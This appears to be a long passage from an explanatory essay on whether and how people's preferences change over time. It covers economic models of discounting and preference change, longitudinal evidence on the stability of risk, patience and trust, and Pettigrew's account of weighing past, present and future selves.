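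Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose a more cautious standard, on which one option is better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. This standard never overrules anyone's choices, but it can't rank the two ways of life, because the man chooses differently depending on what he is used to. It is most useful when a policy leaves people with options they would prefer whatever their habits.

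One could instead adopt a rule about which preferences count. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) calls such a rule a welfare selector, and points out that it has to be stable even when someone can choose or manipulate the institutions that shape preferences. Otherwise a company could make its product beneficial by definition, just by making people want it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises this worry about AI systems that learn which emotional states keep people using a platform. It argues that satisfying a preference induced by such a system is not the same as flourishing, which requires informed commitments that people endorse on reflection and remain able to revise. This is a plausible objection to manipulation, but it helps less with the wine drinker, who might calmly endorse either way of life once he was used to it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would combine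 a person's preferences from different times, which requires deciding how much weight to give each.

### Telling impatience from changed utility

Changing tastes also make it hard to measure how much people discount the future. An agent in the first section planned to wait for 12 units of utility but took 10 a year earlier because his discount factor had fallen. Another agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 could do the same if the value he placed on the later reward fell from 12 to 11. Discounted by a year, that reward would be worth only 9.9 to him, less than the 10 he could have immediately. The two agents make the same choices, but only the first has become less patient.

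Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, solves this problem for a certain class of agents. His method is to offer people the *same* improvement during different periods of time. Imagine a woman in a noisy flat who can have a quiet one for a while. Let D(t) be the discount factor for a delay of *t* years. In Webb's model, the value to her of having the quiet flat from time *s* to time *t* is

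(utility of quiet − utility of noise) × (D(s) − D(t))

The difference in utility is the same in both periods, so it cancels out when she compares them. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the first year has a weight of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The period from one year to about 2.12 years from now has the same weight, 0.9 − 0.8. She is therefore indifferent between a quiet year now and about 1.12 quiet years starting a year from now, however much she values quiet.

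If quiet matters less to her next year, she should still give the same answer about the same delays. If she comes to prefer noise, the researcher can use a different improvement. Webb proves that, given some basic conditions, an agent's answers to such comparisons stay the same from one date to the next if and only if she keeps the same schedule of discount factors, however her utility changes. He also allows comparisons in which the rest of the two plans differ, as long as she is indifferent between the plans before the improvement.

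A researcher who has established that the discount factors are stable can test whether utility has changed. In Webb's model, utility hasn't changed if the agent satisfies time invariance, which means that her ranking of options depends on delays and not on the date. Webb notes that Halevy's experiment rejected time invariance for all but small stakes. This alone doesn't show that utility changed, because a change in discounting would also violate time invariance.

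Webb is mainly concerned with governments, which often keep a schedule of discount rates while ministers with different values come and go. The United States uses a constant annual rate of 2 percent to evaluate public projects. Britain starts at 3.5 percent and uses lower rates for longer delays. In Webb's model, only a constant rate ensures that two fixed calendar periods with equal weight today still have equal weight when officials compare them later.

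The model assumes that people judge the whole future by their current utility and don't expect it to change. It also assumes that utility at each moment depends only on what happens at that moment. It therefore fits the woman who divided her 10.5 units equally because she didn't foresee her habit, but not the one who foresaw it. If a year in a quiet flat would make noise harder to bear afterwards, and she knew this, the improvement would affect later years and no longer cancel out.

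### Three models of how preferences change

Saying that tastes depend on the past doesn't explain when or why they change. Dietrich and List, who criticised attempts to treat every change of preference as learning, suggest that people's preferences change when the features of their options that motivate them change. Suppose the bus is more punctual and the train is quieter. A commuter ranks punctuality and quiet together first, then punctuality alone, then quiet alone, then neither. While both features motivate her, she takes the bus. If punctuality stops motivating her, she takes the train, although she has learned nothing and her ranking of these combinations hasn't changed.

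Dietrich and List's model predicts that her old preference will return if punctuality starts to matter to her again, and that she will never choose the train while both features motivate her. The second prediction seems too strict, since someone who cares about both features can surely come to care more about quiet. The model doesn't explain how the ranking of combinations could change, or why a feature starts or stops motivating someone. A defender of stable tastes could even say that the ranking is her fundamental preference.

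Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people choose their preferences by adopting worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. Someone deciding whether to adopt a new worldview considers what it would lead her to do. She judges this partly by the new worldview and partly by her present one. If λ (lambda) is the weight on her present worldview, the value of a future action is

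(1 − λ) × its utility under the new worldview + λ × its utility under the present one

People with a low λ have what Bernheim and colleagues call a flexible mindset.

Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, analyses a case that can be illustrated by a woman torn between career and family. She can take a demanding job, stay at home, or work part-time. A pure careerist would value the job at 1 and staying at home at −3, a purely family-minded person would do the reverse, and both would value part-time work at 0. She is an equal mixture of the two, so she values the job and staying at home at −1 each, and works part-time. If she became a careerist, she would take the job and enjoy it, but her present self would dislike that choice. If λ is the weight she gives to her present self's valuation, becoming a careerist is worth (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 −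 2λ. She becomes one if λ is below one half. If λ is higher, she remains divided and keeps working part-time.

Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people with inflexible mindsets would end up with a pure worldview. Liu's example disproves this, but it depends on part-time work having exactly the same value under both worldviews. If the value were even slightly higher under one, the person in the example would eventually reach a pure worldview in any equilibrium of the model, though she might work part-time for many years first.

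The model predicts that people will drift towards outlooks that let them enjoy what they do. Liu proves that, along an equilibrium path without randomness, a suitably discounted measure of experienced utility never falls. He warns that this result doesn't show that a policy is better just because it leads people to adopt such preferences. The model takes the available worldviews as given and lets people adopt any mixture of them freely. But many people who would be happier if they cared less about success find they can't simply decide to.

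In a third model, by the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli, preferences change when an experience is intense enough to overcome a person's commitment to them. Two students prefer medicine to physics, and both see a patient die. The experience has an intensity of 7 and pushes them towards physics. One student's commitment to his preference is 6, so he changes his mind, while the other's is 8, so she doesn't. Commitment differs from strength of desire. A fickle lover may want someone desperately and lose interest within days, while almost everyone has a weak but very durable preference for $1,010 over $1,000.

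When an experience does change someone's mind, the model predicts that she gives up the preferences she is least committed to. Suppose a student ranks medicine first, biology second and physics third. Her commitment is 3 to preferring medicine to physics, 4 to preferring biology to physics, and 1 to preferring medicine to biology. She then has an experience that favours physics over medicine. Moving physics to the top would mean abandoning commitments worth 3 + 4 = 7, while moving medicine to the bottom would mean abandoning only 3 + 1 = 4. So if the experience has an intensity above 4, she moves medicine to the bottom and chooses biology, even though the experience only favoured physics over medicine.

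This prediction is more specific than the other models' predictions, but testing it requires measuring intensity and commitment before anyone knows whose preferences will change. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is as a rough measure of its intensity. That measure suits a patient's death better than a habit, which usually builds up through many mild experiences. In their model, a mild experience has no effect on a firm preference, and they leave open what makes commitments grow or weaken.

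Each model can explain the Haifa parents if their preferences did change. Consideration for the teachers may have stopped motivating them, or they may have come to see lateness as something they could buy. Perhaps they were only weakly committed to punctuality, so a notice on a board was enough to change their preferences. These explanations all rely on something that Gneezy and Rustichini didn't measure. A researcher could ask parents beforehand how much they minded keeping a teacher waiting and how committed they were to being on time, and then at least check whether the answers predicted who started coming late.

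## How far measured preferences change over the years

Researchers often study whether preferences change by asking the same people the same questions months or years apart, usually about risk, patience or generosity. Questioning the Haifa parents before and after the fine would have been a small study of this kind.

### Two measures of stability, and the effect of noise

When researchers measure the same people's preferences on two dates, they report the shift in the group's average answer and the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. The correlation is close to 1 if people keep their relative positions, and close to 0 if the earlier answers don't predict the later ones.

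To show how much preferences have changed, a study needs both the correlation between earlier and later ratings and the change in their average. Suppose four people rate their willingness to take risks at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. If a recession lowers every rating by 2, the correlation is 1, although everyone has changed. If the ratings become 8, 6, 4 and 2 instead, the average stays the same, although the order of the four people has reversed.

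Noise makes individual preferences look less stable than they are. People misread questions, lose concentration, or answer differently when they're in a bad mood. Suppose half the variation in a group's answers comes from lasting differences between people and the other half from random error. The measure's *reliability*, the share of variation that isn't random error, is then 0.5. Answers on two dates will correlate at about 0.5 even if nobody's preferences have changed. If the preferences themselves correlate at 0.8 after ten years, the answers will correlate at only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

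Researchers need measurements over several intervals, not just on two dates, to separate noise from real change. Random error lowers the correlation between measurements by the same proportion after a week as after ten years, while real change lowers it more as time passes. Noise affects averages less because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

### Patience

Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, studied visitors to a Boston centre that helps low-income people with their tax returns. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 and a smaller sum that would arrive one or six months sooner. One participant in ten received the money from one of these choices.

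The group's choices were almost identical in the two years. About 55 percent preferred $35 today to $50 in a month, but only about 40 percent preferred $35 in six months to $50 in seven. Meier and Sprenger point out that someone can be time inconsistent and still have stable preferences, if she is impatient only when she could have the money today and answers the same way every year.

Only 203 people gave usable answers in both years. They made the same choice 73 percent of the time.

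| What Meier and Sprenger compared | Correlation after one year |
|---|---|
| Individual choices | 0.46 |
| The point at which a person switched to the later payment | 0.43 |
| Calculated extra weight on the present | 0.36 |
| Calculated monthly discount factor | 0.25 |

The calculated figures may look less stable partly because each person's rest on just three switching points.

Meier and Sprenger simulated people whose preferences never change but who sometimes make mistakes, to see what correlation stable preferences would produce. The correlation between choices was only 0.09 when the simulated people made as many mistakes as the researchers had estimated from their own data. It was 0.45, almost the same as the real correlation, when they made fewer mistakes, as in some earlier experiments. But the simulated people all had identical preferences, so we can infer little from this match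 about whether real people kept their relative positions. More than 99 percent of the simulated people also contradicted themselves, for example by turning down an immediate $47 but accepting $44, compared with only 14 percent of the real participants.

The tax records are better evidence that noise caused much of the instability. About 44 percent of the people who came back had seen their income rise or fall by at least 30 percent, yet changes in income, employment and family size barely predicted whose choices would change.

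### Risk

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of attitudes to risk from 33 long-running surveys of 579,114 people. They estimated reliability from how correlations between repeated measurements fell as the time between them grew.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind |
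|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported behaviour | Number of drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Experimental task | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A typical lottery task would therefore produce a correlation of only about 0.25 between results on two dates even if nobody's attitude to risk had changed. Economists have traditionally preferred such tasks because people can win real money, but the tasks are a poor way to tell whether a particular person has changed.

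Self-ratings and reported behaviour show real change, since their correlations fall substantially over longer intervals. Self-ratings are most stable in middle age. The reliability of reported behaviour is 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for ethical risks. But a person may keep smoking without having a stable taste for risk. In Becker and Murphy's model, past consumption can keep a smoker smoking, and Bagaïni and colleagues warn that reported behaviour reflects addiction and opportunity as well as preference.

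Different measures of risk attitudes also correlate only weakly with each other. The average correlation between any two is 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it is about 0.1 or less. Noise doesn't seem to be the main reason, since differences in reliability account for less than 1 percent of the variation in these correlations. A person may have several attitudes to risk, which may change differently over time.

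Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) are more optimistic. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, they combined 39 measures and found a general factor that was stable over time. Both results can be right, because combining measures cancels out errors and what is specific to each one. The general factor may describe how adventurous someone is overall without predicting whether she will buy insurance.

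Preferences can also fluctuate between surveys. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily answers that 2,266 people gave during 2020 to questions about risk and patience. The answers changed with the number of Covid hospitalisations, although comparisons between whole survey waves suggested stability. Researchers using an annual survey would have missed these changes or mistaken them for noise.

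### Generosity and trust

Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, collected correlations over time from earlier studies. In studies with at least 100 people, these ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. The only study of social preferences that large followed 196 Vietnamese people for six years and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.28. The true figures may be lower, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish.

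Chuang and Schechter then analysed their own data from villages in Paraguay, where they had surveyed households four times between 2002 and 2010.

| Measure | Interval | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking, in two different tasks | 2002–2007 | 140 | 0.07 |
| Risk-taking, in the same task | 2007–2009 | 49 | −0.06 |
| Patience | 2007–2009 | 49 | 0.43 |
| Money given anonymously to another household | 2007–2009 | 41 | −0.11 |
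| Stated trust in fellow villagers | 2002–2007 | 123 | 0.14 |
| Stated trust in fellow villagers | 2007–2009 | 49 | 0.53 |
| Stated trust in fellow villagers | 2002–2010 | 39 | 0.44 |

Confusion explains some of the low correlations for risk. In 2007, 19 percent of respondents said they would rather have 50,000 guaraníes for certain than an equal chance of 50,000 or 100,000, even though the gamble could not leave them worse off, and in 2009, 27 percent did. If as many people picked the better option by luck, 38 percent didn't understand the question in 2007 and 54 percent didn't in 2009. Leaving out those who chose the worse option did not raise the correlations, but the lucky guessers would still have been included.

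If trust drifted steadily, its correlation should have been lower over eight years than over five. The groups in the table differ, but Chuang and Schechter repeated the comparison with the 39 people who answered in 2002, 2007 and 2010 and again found no significant decline. They suggest that most of the variation is measurement error. But trust is partly a belief, so a woman may give the same answer for eight years because her neighbours have stayed honest. Her answers are then evidence about her neighbours as much as about her preferences.

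### Whether experience changes attitudes to risk

Large shocks should be a good test of whether experience changes preferences, but the results conflict. Of the studies of natural disasters that Chuang and Schechter cite, five found that people became more averse to risk, six found that they became less averse, and two found no consistent effect. Most researchers had no measurements from before the disaster, so they compared victims with people who may already have differed from them before it.

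In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) studied people's experience of the stock market over their lifetimes rather than the effect of a single event. They used American surveys of household finances from 1960 to 2007, calculated the stock returns each person had lived through, and estimated from the data how much weight recent years carried. Each survey covered different households, so the data can't show how any one person changed. But people of different ages have lived through different markets, and the differences between age groups change from year to year. This let Malmendier and Nagel separate the effect of experience from the effects of age and of the current state of the market.

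People who had lived through low returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks. According to *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (Gorman 2009), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, people at the 90th percentile of experienced returns were 10.6 percentage points more likely to own stocks than people at the 10th. Overall, 28.5 percent of people owned stocks.

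Malmendier and Nagel use the crash of 2008 to illustrate how the effect fades. American stocks lost about 36 percent after inflation that year, instead of gaining their usual 8. For a 30-year-old in 2009, the year 2008 made up 6.7 percent of the weight in her experienced return, so the crash lowered that return by about 3 percentage points (0.067 × 44). This should make people her age about 6 percentage points less likely to own stocks, compared with 3 points for 60-year-olds. The weight on 2008 falls to 3.8 percent by the time she is 40 and to 1.7 percent by the time she is 60.

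The cause may be a difference in beliefs rather than tastes. People who had lived through low returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, which is a reason to avoid stocks whatever one's attitude to risk. Bad years for stocks discouraged people from holding stocks but not bonds, and bad years for bonds did the reverse. A general change in the taste for risk should have affected both. Malmendier and Nagel did not try to separate the two explanations, but this pattern seems to me to favour beliefs.

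In *Searching for preference stability in a state dependent world*, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested Stigler and Becker's claim that behaviour changes only when circumstances do. According to the 2014 version of their study, 121 women from poor districts of New Delhi played experimental games in 2010 and again in 2011. Between the two rounds, 82 of them won places by lottery on a six-month tailoring course, which greatly raised participants' incomes. In one game, each woman decided how much of 50 rupees to stake on an even chance of quadrupling it. In another, she filled bags with beans and chose between a fixed payment per bag and a larger one that depended on matching a rival.

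On average, neither group's attitude to risk or willingness to compete changed significantly, but overconfidence fell. In 2010 the women predicted they would fill 2.9 times as many bags as they managed. In 2011 the ratio was 2.2, probably because they had learned how hard the task was.

The study by Dasgupta and colleagues is a weak test of stable tastes. They count both change and no change among the trained women as consistent with Stigler and Becker, since new circumstances may or may not alter what someone chooses. Only the 39 untrained women could have contradicted the theory, and that group is so small that the results cannot rule out an average rise in risk aversion of about half its starting level. The study also found large differences between the women, contrary to the claim that everyone's tastes are alike, though noisy answers would differ even among people with identical tastes.

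### Whether people expect to change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some recalled how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people wrongly think they have become who they will always be, and so pay too much for future chances to indulge their current tastes.

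The British Psychological Society published a critique pointing out that nobody had followed the same people over time to see whether their predictions were wrong. The 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how different they once were.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler problem, which Berreby explains in an article for *Big Think*. Suppose a woman thinks each of her five favourite things, such as her favourite band and food, has a 40 percent chance of changing within ten years. She expects two changes in total. But if asked about each favourite separately, her best answer is always that it will stay the same, so she predicts none. People ten years older will remember two changes on average, and she will seem to have underestimated change although she made no mistake. According to Berreby, only one of the studies avoided this problem, by asking people directly how much their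 personalities had changed or would change.

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction*, used a survey that followed 2,390 American adults over time. Most predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues, in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same data and concluded that people systematically expect too little change. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020) defends the original result. Even if this dispute were settled, the answer would be only indirect evidence about preferences, because someone can become less satisfied with her life while still wanting the same things.

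### Which preferences can be treated as stable

How stable a preference needs to be depends on its use. An economist predicting how a large group will trade present money against future money needs only a stable average, and the Boston study supports assuming one for a year in ordinary times. For a financial adviser, who needs to know about a particular client, the client's own rating of her willingness to take risks is a reasonable guide for a few years, especially in middle age, but a single lottery choice is not. The adviser should also ask again after a market crash.

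For decisions that reach decades ahead, such as choosing a pension plan, the evidence does not justify treating an individual's preferences as fixed. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks retain some predictive value over long periods, but they drift. The studies of patience in Chuang and Schechter's review cover two years at most. Experimental measures of generosity are too noisy to support a firm conclusion about individuals, and the evidence on values from Quoidbach and colleagues consists of what people remember about their past values and predict about their future ones.

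Even with better measurement, researchers would still observe choices and answers rather than fundamental preferences. Suppose a woman's utility is the logarithm of her total money, and she can have $50 for certain or an even chance of $110 or nothing. If she has $100, the gamble is worth the same to her as having about $145 for certain, so she takes the $50 and has $150. If she has $1,000, the gamble is worth the same as about $1,054, more than the $1,050 she would have by taking the $50, so she accepts it. Her choice has changed even though her utility function is the same. If she had also become much more cautious as she grew richer, she might have refused the gamble both times, and a researcher would have recorded a stable preference even though her utility function had changed.

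Measured patience may also change because people's circumstances change, even if their preferences don't. Chuang and Schechter describe a study by Carvalho and colleagues in which low-income Americans were more eager for immediate money just before payday than just after, but equally patient at both times about other rewards. They were probably short of cash before payday, and a researcher who offered only money could have concluded that their patience changed every payday.

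## Whose preferences should count when one's own will change

Some choices change what the chooser wants, so her preferences before and after the choice can favor different options. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes his long struggle over whether to adopt a child. He valued time with friends more than the time he would spend as a parent, but he had seen this preference reverse in people who had children. He should stay childless according to his current values but adopt according to the values he might well acquire.

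Suppose a violinist has to choose between joining a touring orchestra and training as a nurse. She expects to tire of touring after some years, but nursing would make her care more about looking after people.

| Career | Her rating now | Rating by the person she would become |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 10 | 4 |
| Nursing | 7 | 12 |

These numbers are decision utilities for each life as a whole, so the rows are not utility profiles.

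### Only present preferences count

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) examines the present-aim theory, which holds that a person has most reason to do whatever best achieves her present aims. On this theory, the violinist should join the orchestra. That needn't be reckless, because her present aims may include being content in ten years, and her rating of 10 already reflects this.

Parfit used the theory against people who think that reason requires self-interest. They say the violinist must give up some of what she wants now for the sake of her later self, but need not do so for strangers. Parfit asked why the difference between people should matter so much and the difference between times not at all. He argued that if an aim can give her a special reason because it is hers, it could also give her one because she has it now.

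Yoaav Isaacs (2020) thinks standard decision theory already answers this question, since it requires an agent to maximise expected utility by her current beliefs and utilities. So if she expects to want something she now firmly opposes, she should try to stop her later self from getting it.

Pettigrew considers a similar challenge from Sarah Moss, that a person's present utilities already include whatever consideration she wants to give her other selves. He replies that utilities measure how strongly she desires things at a given time, and that which desires she should act on is a separate question. This shows that the question makes sense, but a present-aim theorist can still answer "only the present ones". Pettigrew's better objection is that this answer makes the present self a dictator, because the person could never give up her current values unless doing so served them.

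In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden also denies that a person's attitudes at other times have special authority, but for a different reason. He imagines a machine that scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller. Hedden says we can work out what each duplicate should believe from her evidence alone, without settling that question. He concludes that what a person ought to believe doesn't depend on who she used to be, and that she should treat her own beliefs at other times as she treats other people's.

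That argument is about belief, but in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Hedden defends the same view of rationality in general. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, explains that Hedden rejects any requirement to keep one's ultimate preferences fixed or to defer to future ones. But Hedden isn't a present-aim theorist, because he thinks only one set of ultimate preferences is rational. On this view, the violinist should ask which life would really be better. Hedden argues that basic truths about value don't depend on experience, so an ideally rational person would know them all. Lenman finds this far too quick, and doubts that there are many such truths independent of human nature and society.

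Views on which only present preferences count seem to permit waste. In a variation on one of Parfit's cases, a Russian nobleman gives money to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in old age, and the gifts cancel out. At every age, he would have preferred keeping the money to making both gifts. Hedden answers that rationality applies to single acts, not to sequences of acts. On his view, stable intentions, like a good memory, are useful but not rationally required.

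This describes the nobleman fairly, since he acted sensibly by his own standards on both occasions, but it is less convincing about ordinary projects. A review of *Reasons without Persons* points out that finishing a degree takes a stable commitment to a subject, and *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one rational requirement extends over time, namely to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Dizikes (2026), in *Using reason, again and again*, quotes Hedden as still placing rationality in "the time slice, not the temporally extended person".

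### Counting all times equally

Thomas Nagel defended the opposite view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If a woman will need Italian in Rome next month, she has a reason to start learning it today, even if she has no desire to. Nagel thought she could deny this only by treating her future as less real than her present. His principle resembles Sidgwick's equal concern for every part of a life, but it applies to reasons for action as well as to pleasures.

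If the violinist gives her two ratings of each career equal weight, the orchestra averages 7 and nursing 9.5, so she should become a nurse. Equal weight also gives sensible advice about temptation. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes a man who wants to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that afterwards he will again think five would have been better. Most people side with the calmer preferences he has before and after. If every minute of his day counts equally, the urge to stay online carries little weight because it is brief.

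Past preferences are harder for the view that all times count equally. One of Pettigrew's characters wanted for years to play in a band, but has recently lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If every year counted equally, her many years of wanting to be a musician could outweigh her present wish, and she would have to join the band, which few people would advise. A defender of equal weight can exclude preferences that a person has given up, but then all times no longer count equally.

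### Three alternatives that Pettigrew rejects

Pettigrew also considers three ways of denying that a person has to choose between her present and later preferences.

Perhaps her utility never really changes. Pettigrew imagines liking lemon sorbet best on Mondays and chocolate ice cream best on Fridays. If a friend offers on Monday to bring him one on Friday, he should ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating throughout, and only the source of that pleasure changes. This reasoning uses Stigler and Becker's account of taste to give advice, and Pettigrew accepts it for cases like this.

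It is harder to say what the violinist values throughout. The best answer may be that she always values getting what she prefers at the time. Each moment's worth then depends on how well it satisfies her preferences at that moment. But this rule gives no weight to what she wants now for her later life. If she would one day rate nursing at 4.1 and the orchestra at 4, she would have to become a nurse even if the idea appalled her today. The rule also gives the wrong result for a woman who badly wants to have written a novel, doesn't enjoy writing, and will stop caring about having written it once the book is finished. She never gets what she wants while she wants it, so under the rule she shouldn't begin. Pettigrew thinks it is clearly rational for her to work towards something she values.

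A second alternative, close to one Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed, is that people should consult their preferences about their preferences. A man who enjoys reality television might wish he were someone who enjoyed Handel. On this view, if the violinist would rather have a nurse's values, she should become a nurse. Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences often change too. The violinist may be glad now to have a musician's values and equally glad later to have a nurse's. He also sees no reason why the higher-order preference should always take priority. The man could decide that his wish to like Handel is snobbery, and give up that wish rather than stop watching reality television.

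The remaining alternative is that there is one true utility function, and a change in someone's values is a change in her beliefs about it. Pettigrew describes a twenty-year-old who thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, and a civilian's life is worth 5. Her estimate for the soldier's life is also 5, so she is indifferent. By thirty she expects to be convinced one way or the other, but she doesn't know which. She can treat that future conviction as evidence she doesn't have yet, and decide by her present estimate, which already allows for what she might learn.

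This would solve the whole problem, but Pettigrew thinks it requires too many facts about value. Most people would agree that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger. It is much less plausible that there is a fact about whether self-direction is better than conformity, and by exactly how much. Hedden's view faces the same objection, since he also thinks only one set of ultimate preferences is rational.

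### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew proposes to treat a person's past, present and possible later selves as a group that must decide together. For matters of fact, he thinks the present self can rely on her own beliefs, because all the selves want to believe the truth and she can take account of whatever she learns from their beliefs. But selves with different values don't share a goal in this way. A later self who cares more about nursing hasn't made a mistake, and she could complain of unfairness if the decision ignored her.

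The selves could simply vote, but a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow limits what any method based only on rankings can do. With three or more options, no such method can always respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options only by how the members rank that pair, and avoid giving one member the final say. Pettigrew therefore combines utilities, which also record how strongly each self prefers one option to another:

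utility of an option = (past weight × past self's utility) + (present weight × present self's utility) + (later weight × later self's utility)

The weights add up to 1, and the future self is the one the option would produce. Suppose the violinist gives no weight to her past self, 0.6 to her present self and 0.4 to her future self. The orchestra then scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and nursing scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 12 = 9. With these weights she should become a nurse, although she now prefers the orchestra. The orchestra scores higher only if the weight of her present self is above 8/11, or about 0.73.

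Past preferences can also change the result. Suppose that at eighteen she would have rated the orchestra at 12 and nursing at 2. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for past, present and future preferences, the orchestra scores 8.6 and nursing 7.5.

An average can also give advice where simpler rules fail. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses someone considering marriage who will prefer to be single if she marries and married if she stays single. Advice to do whatever she will later prefer doesn't help her, because she will regret either choice. But suppose she now rates both lives at 5, and would come to rate married life at 3 if she married and single life at 4 if she didn't. A weighted average of her present and later ratings favours staying single, as long as the weights are the same for both options and her later ratings get some weight.

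### Comparing the utilities of different selves

This advice assumes that the married self's 3 and the single self's 4 are on the same scale, although only one of these selves will ever exist. The violinist's decision depends on a similar assumption. If both of her later ratings are twice as high as they should be on her present scale, the correct figures are 2 and 6, and the orchestra wins by 6.8 to 6.6.

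The zero point matters as well. If only the nurse's scale starts 5 points too high, her 12 is really a 7, and nursing drops to 7.0, below the orchestra's 7.6. Such an error can affect one score alone because each career produces a different later self. If the same later self rated both careers, the error would raise both scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

Economists usually measure utility by asking what odds would make a person indifferent between a given outcome and a gamble on her best and worst possible outcomes. Her answer places the outcome between her own best and worst, but doesn't show how her best outcome compares with that of a past or future self.

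One could give every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise his utility for lemon ice cream just by imagining a new worst outcome, since that would become the bottom of his scale. Another idea is to look for something a person values equally before and after the change, such as a flavour of ice cream. But when her rating of a career changes, so does her rating of every complete life that includes it, whatever ice cream she eats. At most, the difference in utility between eating chocolate and eating vanilla stays the same, which fixes the size of the units but not the zero point.

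Pettigrew's own method is to match differences. After some years, the nurse might judge that her opinion of nursing has risen by exactly as much as she once preferred the orchestra to office work. If she used to rate the orchestra at 10, nursing at 7 and office work at 5, nursing has risen by 5 points to 12. Another such judgement fixes the rest of her scale.

But the violinist has to choose before she can make these judgements, and even the nurse has to remember how strongly she once wanted other things. Ahmed (2021), in a review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, questions whether a person can compare the utilities of her different selves. The difficulty is real, but a rough comparison is sometimes enough. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, nursing scores higher as long as the nurse's rating is above 8.5, so the violinist doesn't need to know that it is exactly 12.

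### What fixes the weights

If the violinist gives her present self a weight of 0.7, nursing scores 8.5 and the orchestra 8.2, but at a weight of 0.75 the orchestra scores 8.5 and nursing 8.25. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, complains that the theory gives little practical guidance, because rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. Nearly any decision can be made to fit some set of weights.

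Pettigrew admits that rationality places few limits on the weights, but he thinks some choices are more reasonable than others. A self deserves more weight if it is psychologically closer to the present one, through shared memories, beliefs and values. This weighting keeps people from abandoning their values whenever others would be easier to satisfy. Past selves deserve some weight if the present self benefits from their sacrifices, as the violinist does if she gave up her evenings at eighteen to practise.

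If the weights can differ between options, as Pettigrew's formula allows, giving less weight to unfamiliar selves can make an option score higher because it would change the person more. Suppose a man now rates a career at 10 but would come to rate it at 0. If he would otherwise remain much the same, his later self might get a weight of 0.4 and his present self 0.6, so the career scores 6. If the career would also turn him into a near stranger, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, so it scores 9, although he would hate it just as much. He can avoid this by using the same weights for every option, but then he can't reduce a later self's weight for the particular options that would change him most.

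### Values that one now finds repugnant

In Parfit's original case, the young nobleman will one day inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to.

A weighted average doesn't reliably support the young man. Suppose he rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the greedy landowner he may become would rate keeping it at 100 and giving it away at 0. With weights of 0.9 for his present self and 0.1 for the landowner, keeping the land still wins by 10 to 9. To prevent this however strong the landowner's desires are, he would have to give that later self no weight at all, which Pettigrew's formula permits but doesn't explain.

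Burri shows with two cases that psychological distance is not a good explanation. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should make the commitment. Fernanda, by contrast, now wants the portraits but will later want to give the money away. If closeness to the present self decides the weights, she should commit to the portraits. But Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

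This requires some values to be better than others, but it doesn't require one true utility function. Someone can refuse to count greed or cruelty without believing there is a fact about whether music is better than nursing. Pettigrew's argument from fairness fits this compromise, because a committee treats a member unfairly if it ignores his reasonable wishes, but not if it ignores his wish to hurt people.

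People who deny that any values are better than others have fewer grounds for excluding the landowner's preferences. The nobleman can still exclude them because he hates what the landowner stands for, but the landowner will one day have the same reason to exclude the nobleman's. Whether or not some values are better, the nobleman can disregard the landowner's politics and still provide for his welfare, by giving away the estates but keeping enough for the old man to live on.

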